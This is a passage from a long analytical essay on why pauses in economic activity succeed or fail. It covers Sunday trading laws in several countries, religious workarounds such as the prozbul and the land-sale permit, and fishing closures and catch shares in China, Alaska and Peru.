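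Connecticut provides some evidence on how much Sunday trade is new. In May 2012 it began to allow Sunday sales of beer in grocery stores and of all alcohol in liquor stores. *The Impact of Repealing Sunday Blue Laws on Alcohol Sales*, by Connolly, Graziano and colleagues, compares Connecticut with 24 states whose laws did not change. Grocery stores sold more beer for about seven weeks, but the difference then faded. Small liquor stores had wanted to keep the ban because they expected to pay to open for a seventh day without selling much more. The study found no lasting effect on the sales, employment or survival of either kind of store. However, its business records seem to round employment to the nearest five or ten, which could hide changes at a shop with three staff.

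### Shared leisure and wasted hours

A closing law also affects people who don't own shops. In *Blue Laws* (an American name for Sunday closing laws), Burda and Weil describe two ways such a law could make a whole society better off.

In their model, half the families work in factories and half in shops, and each day runs from 0 to 1. Everyone works for a time *h*. Factory workers start at 0, while shop workers start later and finish at the legal closing time, *T*. Each family therefore has *T* − *h* of free time while the other group is working and 1 − *T* while everyone is free. If *T* is 0.7 and *h* is 0.5, each family has 0.2 of the day free while the others work and 0.3 free with everyone else. If the closing time moves to 0.8 and working hours stay the same, shared leisure falls from 0.3 to 0.2, although everyone has as much free time as before.

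People may value time off more when others have it too, because they can spend it with friends and relatives who work elsewhere. But no one can arrange shared time off alone. If a shop assistant takes an unpaid Sunday off, her sister at a different shop still has to work.

The other possible benefit is less wasteful competition. A shop that stays open longer may win customers mostly from its rivals, who then stay open longer too. All of them then pay staff for more hours to serve the same number of customers. Burda and Weil model this by assuming that each shop becomes less productive as average opening hours rise. They add that a closing time cannot fully correct both problems, because the hours that give people the right amount of shared leisure may not be the hours that stop the waste.

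If longer opening hours waste labour, closing laws should reduce retail prices. In data from the 50 US states, Burda and Weil found no significant effect on prices, but employment was lower in states with closing laws. Another version of their paper, *Blue Laws*, reports that the laws lowered retail prices and raised pay and productivity. Both versions report fewer jobs, but the evidence on prices is fragile because they disagree.

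Those job losses count against the laws, but they don't settle whether the laws are worthwhile. A day of rest is meant to reduce Sunday work, and Burda and Weil did not measure how much people valued the time they shared.

Opponents of closing laws give more weight to people whose needs differ from the majority's. A parent who works all week may have only Sunday to shop, and a student may want a Sunday job. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, argues that the laws harm workers with unusual schedules. An advocacy page from North Dakota State University adds that workers can judge better than the state how much rest they need. That argument is less convincing where an employer decides who works on Sunday. After repeal in the United States, some employees had to rely on anti-discrimination law to keep their sabbath, but Middle Tennessee State University notes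 that an employer can refuse to accommodate them if doing so would cause undue hardship.

Online shopping strengthens the case for repeal. Robbins (2022), in *The Obsolescence of Blue Laws in the 21st Century*, argues that closing laws now do little to stop Sunday commerce and mainly burden physical shops. A furniture shop may still lose a Sunday sale to a website, even if its neighbour is also closed.

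### From religious duty to day of rest

All thirteen American colonies had Sunday closing laws, and by the end of the 19th century nearly every state restricted some Sunday activity. The laws' religious purpose became a legal weakness because the US Constitution forbids laws that establish a religion. In *McGowan v. Maryland* (1961), department store employees fined for selling goods such as floor wax and toys on a Sunday argued that the law existed to encourage churchgoing. The Supreme Court acknowledged this origin but noted that legislators had since removed most of the religious language, and it accepted a shared day of leisure as a secular purpose.

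Even with a secular purpose, Sunday closing laws burdened some shopkeepers more than others. In *Braunfeld v. Brown*, decided the same year, Orthodox Jewish shopkeepers in Philadelphia pointed out that they already closed on Saturdays for religious reasons, so the law left them five days to trade while their Christian competitors had six. The court upheld the law. Chief Justice Earl Warren suggested in his opinion that an exemption might give these shopkeepers an advantage, since they could open on Sunday while their competitors had to stay closed.

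*McGowan* also gave opponents a new legal argument, because the court warned that a closing law could be unconstitutional if its choice of banned activities had nothing to do with the state's objective. *The Church vs. the Mall* (Gruber and Hungerman, 2006) reports that Arkansas allowed shops to sell film and flashbulbs on Sunday but not cameras, and that some New Jersey counties allowed disposable nappies but not washable ones. Several challenges succeeded because legislators could not explain such distinctions, so exemptions that had probably made the laws easier to live with also helped to end them.

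Most states repealed their general closing laws in the following decades. Gruber and Hungerman list 16 with a clear date of repeal, from Iowa in 1955 to North Dakota in 1991, and 11 of these fall between 1973 and 1985. These dates do not always mark a full repeal. In 1991, according to NDSU, North Dakota only allowed most businesses to open from noon on Sundays. A later bill to repeal the rest of the law passed the House of Representatives 48 to 46 but failed in the Senate 22 to 25. The ban on Sunday morning trading lasted until 2019.

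### Bootleggers and Baptists

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle gave a well-known explanation of why such laws last. Baptists support a law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sunday because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support it because it removes their legal competitors for a day. Politicians can therefore reward the bootleggers while appearing to serve only the public interest. Regulators also like the law because it is simple to administer.

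On this view, a closing law is in danger when either group stops wanting it. Yandle lists several developments that can turn a business against a law that protects it, including new technology, population changes and shifts in the cost of labour or materials. A small grocer may welcome Sunday closing while most of his customers have time to shop during the week. If they take jobs with the same hours as his, he may start to want to open on Sundays.

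Price and Yandle (1987), in *Labor markets and sunday closing laws*, tested the idea on US state laws in 1970 and 1984. States with more union members were more likely to have a closing law, but this link was weaker in 1984. States where more women had jobs were less likely to have one, and this link was stronger in 1984. Both results make sense if unions wanted a guaranteed day off and working women needed more time to shop. Gruber and Hungerman read the study more sceptically, saying that none of the factors it examined was consistently associated with closing laws. The two descriptions may be compatible, since a factor can matter in one year but not the other.

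Individual repeals followed no consistent pattern. In Texas, the regulated businesses themselves lobbied for change. Elsewhere, shops of similar size in the same state disagreed about closing laws, although small shops were more likely to support them. Unions argued on both sides. Sometimes one person had a large influence, as former governor Richard Riley did on South Carolina's repeal. The businessman Sydney Schlesinger helped keep closing laws in and around New Jersey.

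The coalition account can accommodate nearly all of this, which is a weakness, because almost every closing law has had some supporters who believed in it and others who profited from it. To test the account properly, researchers would have to say in advance which groups mattered and how much support each could withdraw before the law fell. Connecticut's liquor stores, for example, had a clear commercial interest in Sunday closing and campaigned for it, but still lost.

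### What repeal changed

Gruber and Hungerman studied whether people go to church less when they can shop instead. They used data from 1973 to 1998 from the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey. Ten states in their sample repealed closing laws in that period, while six others had no change. They compared how Catholic and Protestant attendance changed in the two groups of states, adjusting for differences such as age, education and local unemployment.

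After repeal, church attendance fell by 0.21 points, or about 5% of the average, on a scale from 0 (never) to 8 (several times a week). The share of people who went every week fell by 15%, but the share who never went did not rise, so regular churchgoers seem to have gone less often rather than stopped going. Churches also spent 6.3% less per member, according to the accounts of four large Protestant denominations.

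These results also bear on the coalition account. If legislators repealed closing laws because religious support had already collapsed, church attendance should have been falling beforehand. Gruber and Hungerman found no sign of a decline in the two years before repeal, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out one as large as the decline that followed. Attendance is also only a rough measure of how hard churches will fight for a law.

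The fall after repeal is better evidence, because membership of other clubs and groups did not decline at the same time. It suggests that closing laws helped to sustain the congregations that supported them. A state that repeals its law may therefore find it harder to bring back, since churches will have fewer people attending and less money to campaign with.

Other effects are more doubtful. In a survey that followed the same young people over time, those who had attended church in 1979 became more likely to drink heavily after repeal, compared with non-attenders in the same state. The increase closed about half the original gap in heavy drinking between the two groups, and a similar increase in marijuana and cocaine use closed roughly the whole gap. David Laband, an economist who co-wrote a history of closing laws, expresses doubts about these results in Liberty, a magazine on religious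 freedom. It is hard to see how such a modest fall in churchgoing could have had so large an effect on drug use.

Lee (2013), in *The Impact of Repealing Sunday Closing Laws on Educational Attainment*, found that repeal also reduced schooling, possibly because more teenagers took jobs. Dawn (2015) puts the loss at 0.11 years of education and a fall of 1.2 percentage points in the chance of finishing high school. If jobs were the reason, some of the extra employment that economists count as a benefit of repeal meant less education for the young people who took it.

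### Open defiance in England and Wales

The Shops Act 1950 banned most Sunday trading in England and Wales, with exceptions that became notorious for their oddities. In 1986 Margaret Thatcher's government tried to repeal the restrictions altogether. Churches and trade unions campaigned against the bill, and the House of Commons rejected it by 296 votes to 282, although the government had a large majority.

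The coalition could stop Parliament from repealing the law but could not make large shops obey it. DIY chains and garden centres opened on Sundays, and several big supermarket chains joined them before Christmas 1991. As in Tel Aviv, fines did little to deter large retailers. Local councils could ask a court for an injunction, which was a more serious threat. But B&Q, a DIY chain, argued that the ban broke European rules on the free movement of goods. Until the courts settled this, a council that closed a shop risked having to compensate it if the council later lost the case.

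The European Court of Justice ruled against B&Q in December 1992. By then, millions of people were used to shopping on Sundays, and the shopworkers' union moved towards accepting limited opening in return for staff protections. The Sunday Trading Act 1994 let small shops open all day on Sundays and limited shops with more than 280 square metres of floor space to six hours. It also gave shopworkers a right to refuse Sunday work.

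Small shops had a reason to defend the new limits, because they could trade while supermarkets were shut. In March 2016 the government tried to let councils extend the hours of large shops, but the House of Commons voted it down by 317 to 286. The old law had survived a similar challenge in 1986, but unlike the new limits, it was widely broken.

### A year without Sunday shopping in Hungary

Hungary's parliament introduced a new ban on Sunday trading in March 2015, at the urging of the small Christian Democratic party in the governing coalition. Most larger shops had to close, while small shops could open if the owner or close family members served the customers. The ban thus had a religious sponsor and businesses that stood to gain, but most Hungarians opposed it, according to opinion polls, and its opponents pressed for a referendum. After Hungary's highest court allowed one in April 2016,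 the government had parliament repeal the ban within days.

Most shops obeyed the Hungarian ban. It failed because people were already used to shopping on Sundays, and because the parliament that had passed it could repeal it just as easily. American and English shoppers in 1950 had never known general Sunday opening, so few of them expected it. But Poland's 2018 trading ban also ended an established habit and lasted much longer than Hungary's, so habit alone cannot explain why some bans lasted and others did not.

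### Constitutional protection in Germany

German legislators have less freedom to repeal Sunday closing. The 1919 constitution protected Sunday as a day of rest and "spiritual elevation", and West Germany kept that wording in its 1949 Basic Law. The states set most shop hours, but the Federal Constitutional Court can overrule them. In December 2009, after complaints from the Protestant and Catholic churches, it struck down a Berlin law that let shops open on all four Sundays before Christmas. The court held that shopkeepers' wish for sales and customers' everyday wish to shop were not enough to justify an exception.

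Unions also use the courts. In July 2026 the service workers' union Verdi challenged Bavaria's newly loosened shop law in the Federal Constitutional Court, having already sued in Bavaria's constitutional court. ntv's *Verdi klagt in Karlsruhe gegen Ladenschlussgesetz* (2026) describes the law as still fairly strict, although it lets small unstaffed shops open all week. By suing over such limited changes, a union can contest the loosening of a closing law before anyone proposes repealing it.

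German retailers do not defend Sunday closing as a group. After the federal government announced longer Sunday hours for bakeries, retail associations demanded complete freedom to open on Sundays, according to ntv's *Handelsverbände fordern vollständige Freigabe der Ladenöffnungszeiten an Sonntagen* (2026). taz's *Streitthema im Einzelhandel* (2026) reports that public opinion is split too.

But shops that have to close still object when a rival may open. The fashion retailer Jost sued the clothing company Betty Barclay in a dispute involving an outlet centre in Zweibrücken, where a special rule allows extra Sunday opening. In June 2026 the Federal Court of Justice rejected a request for a further appeal. Deutsches Verbände Forum's *Nach Abweisung der Nichtzulassungsbeschwerde durch Bundesgerichtshof* reports that a fashion trade association then called for the special rule to be abolished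 immediately. A retailer can consistently want all shops to open and, if that isn't possible, want them all to close.

Germany therefore fits the coalition account only if the union counts as the party with an economic interest. Yandle includes labour among the groups that seek protection through regulation. But the law has also lasted because its supporters do not need a majority in parliament to defend it.

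### Bergen County against its largest mall

Each New Jersey county decides whether to restrict Sunday sales, and Bergen is the only one of the 21 that still does. Its voters refused to end the ban in 1980 and again in 1993, according to KTVU's *Popular New Jersey mall hit with lawsuit for selling clothes on Sunday*. Religion is no longer the main argument for the ban. CoStar News reports that residents of Paramus, a Bergen borough with several large malls, like it because it gives them a day without heavy traffic. In the Christmas season, some used to have trouble getting out of their driveways.

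Bergen County's established malls comply with the Sunday ban. American Dream, a shopping and entertainment centre that opened in East Rutherford in 2019, planned to close its shops on Sundays while its theme parks stayed open. By January 2025 the shops had been opening on Sundays for nearly a year, according to a local news report cited in WHYY's *New Jersey’s massive American Dream mall sued for selling clothes*. The mall's owners say the ban does not apply to them because the state owns the land. The county's executive told Fortune (2025) that the owners had promised him before the mall opened that its shops would close on Sundays, and that breaking this promise gave them an unfair advantage.

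Paramus sued in August 2025. Like the irrigator whose turn comes next on a Valencian canal, it has a strong reason to object, because its own malls lose customers to the one that opens on Sundays. It is less clear whether it has the right to sue. In March 2026 the borough argued that it did because the breaches harmed it economically (Monterose 2026, *NJ Town Says Mall's Sunday Sales Flatly Violate State Law*). The mall replied that Paramus was trying to enforce the law outside its own borders. Its lawyer said that, by the borough's logic, Paramus could also sue a town in the next county for letting its mall open.

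At a hearing on 9 June 2026, Judge Gregg Padovano seemed to share this concern, asking "where does that end?" He also wondered why Paramus did not object to the neighbouring football stadium, which sells merchandise during Sunday games. He reserved judgment on whether to dismiss the case, according to CoStar News' *Judge delays New Jersey blue laws ruling* (2026). East Rutherford says it has no control over the state-owned site, and the state agency that leases out the land says it is only a commercial landlord. If Paramus cannot sue, the law could stay in force while stores at the county's best-known mall ignore it.

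### What the survivors have in common

Germany and Bergen County have made repeal difficult for a temporary majority. German legislators must satisfy a constitutional court, and Bergen County voters have twice rejected Sunday shopping. Hungary's ban had no such protection. England's old law survived an attempt at repeal, but councils lacked a quick and safe way to stop large retailers from breaking it. A lasting law probably needs protection against both repeal and unpunished breaches, because either can end a pause on its own.

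Secular reasons for Sunday closing also seem to help the laws last. A Bergen County driver who wants quiet roads and a German shop assistant who wants the day off can support closing without going to church. Such supporters may replace religious ones as church attendance declines. They can also tell whether the law is working, since they see every Sunday whether the roads are quiet or the shop is shut.

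These conclusions rest on very few cases, which differ from one another in several ways. Germany has a constitutional rule, active unions, strong churches and a long habit of closing, so Germany's experience alone is not enough to tell which of these matters most. Public support for Sunday closing may also be a cause of the legal rule rather than a result of it, since people who value a quiet Sunday are more likely to write it into a constitution and less likely to shop when a store opens illegally.

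Gruber and Hungerman studied 16 American states that all repealed their laws, so comparing them can help explain when states repealed their laws but not why other laws lasted. They left out the other 34 states, including 20 where counties or cities made the rules or information on local laws was missing. Those 20, which include New Jersey, might provide the best test of why some laws lasted. Neighbouring counties often have similar shops, churches and shoppers, so researchers could compare those that required a popular vote for repeal with those where a few officials could decide.

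## Exemptions, workarounds and changes to the calendar

Boat owners in Alanya undermined the fishing rotation within a few years by entering extra boats in the draw. Workarounds have a much longer history in Jewish law, where rabbis have argued for about two thousand years over which ones to allow in the sabbatical year.

### Debts in the sabbatical year

The Torah, the first five books of the Hebrew Bible, requires that every seventh year farmers in the land of Israel let their fields rest and lenders cancel unpaid debts.

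The second command gave people a reason to stop lending. Someone who lent 100 coins in the fifth year and had been repaid only 40 by the end of the seventh lost the other 60. The Torah warns lenders not to refuse the poor because the year of release is near. According to the Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from around 200 CE, lenders refused anyway, so Hillel, a sage of the first century BCE, introduced a document called the *prozbul*.

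The prozbul relies on a narrow reading of the command to cancel debts. An early rabbinic commentary, translated in COJS's *Sifre Deuteronomy 113*, applies the command only to debts the lender still holds, not to those he has passed to a court. By signing a prozbul, a lender declared that he was transferring his debts to the judges, and he could then collect them after the sabbatical year. The notes to Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Sheviit* add that he did not have to deliver the loan documents, because stating his intention was enough.

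Later rabbis wondered how Hillel could set aside a biblical command. One answer, in the passage translated in Posen Library's *Bavli Gittin*, is that the biblical duty no longer applied in his time and earlier rabbis had kept the release going on their own authority, so he was relaxing only a rabbinic rule. But Samuel, a third-century sage, called the prozbul an act of arrogance by judges and said he would abolish it if he could.

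The story of its origin may be unreliable. *The Prozbul*, an essay on a website about the Talmud, argues that the rule about handing contracts to a court came first and that the story about Hillel developed from it. Lenders also had other methods. In a loan document from the Judaean desert, dated 55 or 56 CE, the borrower seems to promise repayment even in a sabbatical year.

Defenders of the prozbul argue that by keeping credit available to the poor, it preserved the law's purpose of helping them. That is plausible, but no lending figures survive to test it. The release itself did not hold, since any lender could escape it by signing a document.

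### Taxes, settlers and the sale of land

Resting the land is much harder for farmers who still owe tax on it. The first-century Jewish historian Josephus preserves a decree by Julius Caesar that excused the Jews from tribute in the sabbatical year. By the third century the exemption had evidently ended. The Babylonian Talmud reports that Rabbi Yannai told farmers to sow in the seventh year because of a Roman tax. Judah the Prince, who led the Jews of Palestine around 200, had already relaxed some of the rules. According to the Jerusalem Talmud, he wanted to go further until another sage, Pinhas ben Yair, objected.

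Yannai's permission was open about what it allowed, and its reason could one day disappear. The device that rabbis adopted in the 1880s was closer to the prozbul. Jewish settlers had begun farming in Palestine again, and according to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Rav Kook's Preface to Shabbat Ha-aretz*, some of their sponsors feared that a fallow year would destroy the new villages. Three scholars in Vilna therefore designed the *heter mekhira*, or sale permit. Farmers sell their land to a non-Jew for the sabbatical year and keep working it, on the view that most of the restrictions then no longer apply. Even with the sale, guidelines reproduced by the blog Daat Torah (2021) restrict four kinds of work that the Torah itself forbids.

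Many settlements used the sale in 1889, 1896 and 1903, although several eminent rabbis opposed it, according to Rav Kook Torah, a website on the teachings of Rabbi Abraham Isaac Kook. Some objected that Jewish law forbids selling land in Israel to non-Jews at all. Baron Edmond de Rothschild, who supported a number of the settlements, ordered their farmers to stop work in 1889, and Jews abroad collected money for settlers who observed the sabbatical year (Sefaria's *Shmita Sourcebook Section V* reprints a contemporary account). Compensation was an alternative to the sale, but it became more expensive as the population grew.

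Kook had opposed the sale while he lived in Europe. He changed his mind after moving to Jaffa and seeing how poor the settlers were, as Israel National News' *The Objection of the Ridbaz* recounts. The rabbi known as the Ridbaz argued that the sale defeated the aim of settling the land, because it gave up the land's holiness. Kook defended it as a temporary measure to sustain the villages until they could observe the year in full.

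This argument is stronger than the one for the prozbul, because a village that failed could never observe a sabbatical year again. But nobody specified when the emergency would end. In 2021 Jerusalem's chief rabbi was still asking Israelis to buy produce from farmers who had sold their land, while some other rabbis preferred to have religious courts distribute the harvest (The Jewish Press, 2021).

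### Polish supermarkets as post offices

Poland's Sunday trading ban applied to two Sundays a month from March 2018 and three from 2019. From 2020 it covered every Sunday except a few before major holidays, under the timetable in the Polish government's *Poland limits Sunday shopping* (2018). The Solidarity trade union proposed the ban, and the Catholic Church supported it. Exempt businesses included petrol stations, florists, cafés, post offices and shops whose owners served customers themselves.

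Many franchisees of Żabka, a large convenience store chain, used the post office exemption to keep selling groceries on Sundays by registering as postal agents. The labour inspectorate tried to stop them but lost in court, according to Notes from Poland's *Government considers changes to close Sunday trading ban loophole* (2019). Competitors then copied them. By the time the government acted, 25 large firms had used the exemption, including the supermarket chains Lidl and Biedronka. Each chain that opened probably made it more costly for the rest to stay closed.

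An official from Solidarity told Wilczek (2021) that legislators may not have expected "such a mockery of Polish law". Since February 2022, a shop has had to earn at least 40% of its monthly revenue from postal services to qualify for the exemption. A supermarket that sells 900,000 zlotys of groceries a month would need 600,000 from postal services, which is hardly possible, while a small post office that sells 9,000 zlotys of snacks needs only 6,000. The finance ministry also required separate monthly sales records for each outlet, so that a chain could not hide a supermarket's sales among those of its other branches.

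A percentage of revenue is much harder to fake than a registration, but the amendment left the other exemptions in place, so shops run by their owners could still open. Retailers looked for other exemptions, and CNE.news' *Sunday is for prayer, not for shopping, says Polish government* mentions a reading club among the new workarounds.

### Whether a day of rest binds machines

German law had exemptions for bakeries and petrol stations, but legislators had not planned for shops without staff. The supermarket chain Tegut opened small automated shops, and in December 2023 Hesse's highest administrative court ruled that they had to close on Sundays. The working-hours law does not apply to machines because it protects employees, according to the trade journal Taxi Times. But the court held that the shop-hours law also protects the quiet of Sunday, according to HDE (2024), the German retail federation.

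A court in Augsburg reasoned similarly in November 2024, ruling that a room with several vending machines counts as a shop because it could disturb Sunday rest, which a single machine usually doesn't (VG Augsburg, *Schließung einer Verkaufsstelle wegen vielfacher Verstöße gegen Ladenschlusszeiten*, 2024). Two higher courts disagreed in 2025 and ruled that shop-hours laws don't cover vending machines, however large or numerous.

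States have meanwhile changed their laws. Mecklenburg-Vorpommern was the first to allow Sunday opening, in January 2024, and others followed with different limits.

| State | Stage | Maximum sales area | Goods | Main other limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesse | Law, July 2024 | 120 m² | Everyday goods | No restocking on Sundays |
| Bavaria | Law, July 2025 | 150 m² | Any | Towns may cut Sunday hours to eight |
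| Schleswig-Holstein | Bill, November 2025 | 350 m² | Mainly food | Only in places with up to 2,500 people |
| Baden-Württemberg | Law, February 2026 | 150 m² | Everyday goods | Closed on four major holidays |

Hessischer Landtag's *Drittes Gesetz zur Änderung des Hessischen Ladenöffnungsgesetzes* states that legislators had to restrict the goods on sale to stop Sunday opening from spreading. A proposal in the parliament of Lower Saxony, Niedersächsischer Landtag, drops the limits on floor area and goods, and names Bavaria's limit as one it deliberately avoids. An exemption in one state can therefore become the starting point for a wider one in another. Sonntagsallianz Baden-Württemberg, an alliance that defends Sunday rest, called its state's plan a change of system disguised as an exception. In October 2026 Brandenburg cleared the way for small automated shops, which ntv's *Landtag macht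 Weg frei für automatisierte Mini-Supermärkte* (2026) describes as a means of supplying rural areas.

An exemption from a pause can be very valuable, partly because it lets a business serve customers while its competitors are closed, as a dispute in Bavaria shows. After complaints about noise and litter, a city limited its roughly 15 unstaffed shops to opening between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. on Sundays and public holidays. The operator of a 23 m² shop ignored the limit. It told the court that about three-quarters of the shop's takings on those days came outside the permitted hours, when most other shops were shut.

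The city ordered the shop to comply and threatened a penalty of €1,000. By the operator's figures, the shop took only about €440 during the forbidden hours on an average Sunday or holiday, so the penalty was a stronger deterrent than Tel Aviv's fines were to supermarkets. The operator argued that Sunday protection was mainly for workers, and it had none in the shop. In an interim ruling of 22 July, *Zum Begriff des normativen Ermessens* (2026), VG Regensburg rejected this argument because the constitution also protects Sunday as a day of spiritual elevation.

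Whether a day of rest applies to machines therefore depends on its purpose. An unstaffed shop can open on Sunday without making a cashier work, but its customers can still disturb the neighbours. The Federal Constitutional Court had not ruled on such shops by November 2025, but it could do so in Verdi's challenge to Bavaria's law.

### Postponing the sacred months

People who control the calendar can move a pause. According to Muslim tradition, Arab tribes before Islam did not fight during four sacred months each year. Three of these came in a row, around the pilgrimage to Mecca, which was a long time for tribes that lived partly by raiding. An official from the Kinana tribe could therefore announce that the last of the three, Muharram, would be an ordinary month that year and that the next month, Safar, would be sacred instead. The tribes could then fight in Muharram, and the year still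 had four sacred months.

The Qur'an (9:37) condemns this postponement, called *nasi'*, as a way to keep the number of sacred months right while allowing what God had forbidden. If the tradition is accurate, this workaround meant that a traveller who relied on peace in Muharram could be attacked, although nobody had formally shortened the truce.

The evidence for the truce itself is fairly good. Procopius, a sixth-century Byzantine historian, mentions about two months around midsummer when Arabs did not raid. Nonnosus, a Byzantine envoy of the same period, describes one month of peace in spring and two in summer. Neither account exactly matches the four months of Muslim tradition, so customs may have varied between tribes.

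The evidence for postponement is weaker. The Qur'an is close in time to the practice but doesn't explain how it worked. The details come from writers such as Ibn Ishaq, who lived more than a century later and may have wanted to make the old religion look corrupt. Some medieval scholars, including al-Biruni, thought that *nasi'* meant adding an extra month every few years to keep the pilgrimage in the same season. In that case, the sacred months would have shifted even if nobody wanted to fight. An inscription from ancient Yemen, centuries older than the Qur'an, supports postponement instead, because it uses a related verb for a community that put off a sacred hunt during a war. Postponement is therefore plausible, but we don't know how often tribes used it to permit fighting.

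Islam removed the discretion to add months by fixing the year at twelve lunar months. As a result, the months move through the seasons, starting about 11 days earlier each solar year, so a fishing closure set by this calendar would soon miss the breeding season.

### Which exemptions empty a pause

The number of people who use an exemption in its first year is a poor guide to how much harm it will do. A better test is how much of the activity would continue if everyone who could profitably qualify did so, and whether the pause would still serve its purpose.

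Suppose a closure exempts boats under six metres, which land 3% of the usual catch. If only the existing small boats fish, the closure still prevents the other 97%. But if the owners of large boats can cheaply buy small ones and land 60% of the usual catch with them, the exemption will eventually undo most of the closure's effect.

Poland's original exemption for post offices fails this test because any grocer could register and keep selling the same goods. The 40% rule passes because a supermarket would have to become a different business to qualify. Schleswig-Holstein's population limit would probably pass too, since a chain cannot move a city's shoppers to a village. Exemptions most threaten a pause when participants can easily rename what they already do, such as selling groceries or training an AI model.

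The purpose has to be specific, because an exemption may serve one aim and defeat another. If every lender signs a prozbul, the poor can still borrow but no debts lapse. If every farmer sells his land for the year, the villages survive but the land does not rest.

An exemption that fails the test may still be better than the collapse of the whole pause, as Kook believed about the land sale. Such an exemption is safer if it ends with the emergency that justifies it, or at least on a set date. Hesse's shop-hours law, including the exemption for automated shops, expires at the end of 2030, so anyone who wants to keep the exemption will have to win another vote.

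## What happens when the activity resumes

A pause can fail even when everyone obeys it, as in the hypothetical bay where owners fitted larger nets. Participants can also prepare during the pause and rush back when it ends.

Short pauses are the easiest for participants to offset. If a rule removes a share *q* of the working time, participants can restore their old output by raising their rate of production by *q*/(1 − *q*) in the time that remains. That is an increase of about 17% for a weekly day of rest, 33% for a pause of three months a year, and 100% for one of six months.

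Suppose 20 boats each land 3 tonnes of fish a day on 200 days a year, or 12,000 tonnes in total. A closure cuts the season by a quarter, to 150 days, and the catch falls to 9,000 tonnes. Fish sell for $1,000 a tonne. A larger boat lands 4 tonnes a day and costs an extra $100,000 a year to run. It would bring in another $150,000 a year, so an owner switches to one. When every owner has done the same, the fleet again lands 12,000 tonnes, and each owner is $100,000 a year worse off than before the closure.

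The authorities could also end the season as soon as the fleet has landed 9,000 tonnes. That would protect the fish, but owners would still buy larger boats. An owner who kept his old boat while the other 19 upgraded would save $100,000, but he would land about 342 tonnes instead of 450 and lose $108,000 in sales. If each owner instead has a right to land 450 tonnes and no more, a larger boat earns him nothing extra.

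| Rule | Boats owners choose | Fishing days | Fleet's catch | Extra cost per owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure alone | Larger | 150 | 12,000 tonnes | $100,000 |
| Closure and total limit | Larger | 112.5 | 9,000 tonnes | $100,000 |
| Closure and individual shares | Old | 150 | 9,000 tonnes | None |

### A halibut season of a day or two

The Pacific halibut fishery off Alaska had a total catch limit but no individual shares. Managers closed the season when they expected the fleet to reach the limit, so the season got shorter as the fleet grew. By the early 1990s, crews on the main grounds could fish for only a day or two a year. They had to go out whatever the weather, and processors had to freeze most of the catch because so much arrived at once.

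In 1995 the US government gave vessel owners individual shares of the total catch. A crew could now wait out a storm without losing fish to its rivals, and the season lengthened to about eight months. The total limit was already in force before the change, so the shares ended the race.

Other fisheries have had similar results. In *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017) matched each of 39 US fisheries that adopted catch shares with a similar fishery that had not, and compared how the timing of the catch changed in the two. On average, shares spread fishing over a longer season. The matching makes it less likely that a general change in prices or weather explains the result. But according to KPBS (2017), the researchers used monthly data, which cannot distinguish a one-day season from a four-week one, so the study may miss some of the most extreme races.

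The health of a fish stock depends mainly on the total catch limit, so a longer season does not necessarily mean a healthier stock. The clearest benefit of catch shares is less waste. In *Slowing the race to fish*, a commentary on their paper, Birkenbach and colleagues explain that crews racing to fish overinvest in their vessels.

### The end of China's summer ban

China's summer ban keeps most boats in port, but they return almost as soon as it ends. Yuan counted an average of about 12,000 lit boats on the last night of the ban and about 25,000 two nights later. The highest nightly average in the weeks before the ban was about 11,000, but this comparison is uncertain because clearer skies in late summer may make boats easier to detect than in spring. Weather cannot easily explain a doubling within two nights, though, because the ban ends on different dates in different sea areas.

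The number of boats then gradually declined. Yuan suggests that the returning fleet may have depleted the stock, which would make further trips less profitable. The surge is large enough to appear in global fishing data, according to Global Fishing Watch's *Rhythms of the wild in global fisheries data*. When the East China Sea ban ended in September 2025, more than 4,000 vessels left port on one day. The authorities sent 81 patrol boats and 38 aircraft to keep order on the crowded routes, according to China Daily's *Vessels set sail as summer fishing moratorium ends on East China Sea* (2025).

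Whether crews also rush to fish before the ban is less clear. Yuan found no sign of a rush and suggests crews were already fishing as much as was profitable. But *The dynamics of the fishing fleet in China Seas*, which used the positions that vessels broadcast, found intensive fishing immediately before the ban as well as after it. Both findings could be right if the same number of boats worked longer hours, or if the larger vessels that broadcast their positions behaved differently from the rest.

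Crews sometimes don't wait for the reopening. The first summer ban, in 1995, covered only certain kinds of gear. *Seasonal Spatial Distribution of Metapenaeopsis provocatoria longirostris*, a study of a shrimp species, reports that this indirectly caused a dramatic increase in another kind of trawling in July and August.

None of these sources measures how much of the ban's benefit the surge cancels. The answer probably depends on the species, because fish that take years to grow large cannot be replaced in one summer. *Fisher behavior matters* simulated the stock of small yellow croaker in one Chinese bay and found that a burst of fishing after the closure could have positive effects. For the longer-lived large yellow croaker, *Climate‐induced habitat suitability changes intensify fishing impacts on the life history* attributes indiscriminate catches of large fish after the closure to weak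 limits on fishing effort.

### Peru's closures and the boats they attracted

Peru's fishery for anchoveta, a small anchovy, is the largest in the world. Catching juveniles does particular harm because they have most of their breeding ahead of them. When boats report many juveniles in one area, the regulator closes it for three to five days. Englander (2022), in *Information and Spillovers from Targeting Policy in Peru's Anchoveta Fishery*, estimated that the 410 closures in the main fishing zone between 2017 and 2019 increased the total catch of juveniles by 48%.

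The regulator closes areas where juveniles are already common, so simply comparing closed areas with open ones would be misleading. Englander identified 973 areas that the regulator could have closed and used more detailed data from fishing firms to compare areas that had similar fish. Crews measure only about 200 of the millions of fish in a typical catch, so some samples contained more juveniles than others by chance, and the regulator was more likely to close the areas those samples came from.

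Crews caught fewer juvenile fish inside an area while it was closed. But they caught more there in the nine or more hours between the closure's announcement and its start, more just outside the boundary during the closure, and more inside after it ended. Together, these increases were larger than the reduction.

The likely reason is that the announcements revealed where the fish were. Boats find no anchoveta in most places, and searching is expensive. When the regulator closed an area, boats that had not fished there the day before caught 87% more juveniles. The juvenile catch of boats that had just been there, and so learnt nothing new, did not change.

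All this happened under a binding limit on the total catch, with a fixed share for each boat. That system had solved the problem of the halibut race. However, because the limit was set in tonnes, it stopped the fleet from landing more fish overall but not from landing younger ones, which the closures were meant to prevent.

### Reefs that reopen for a harvest

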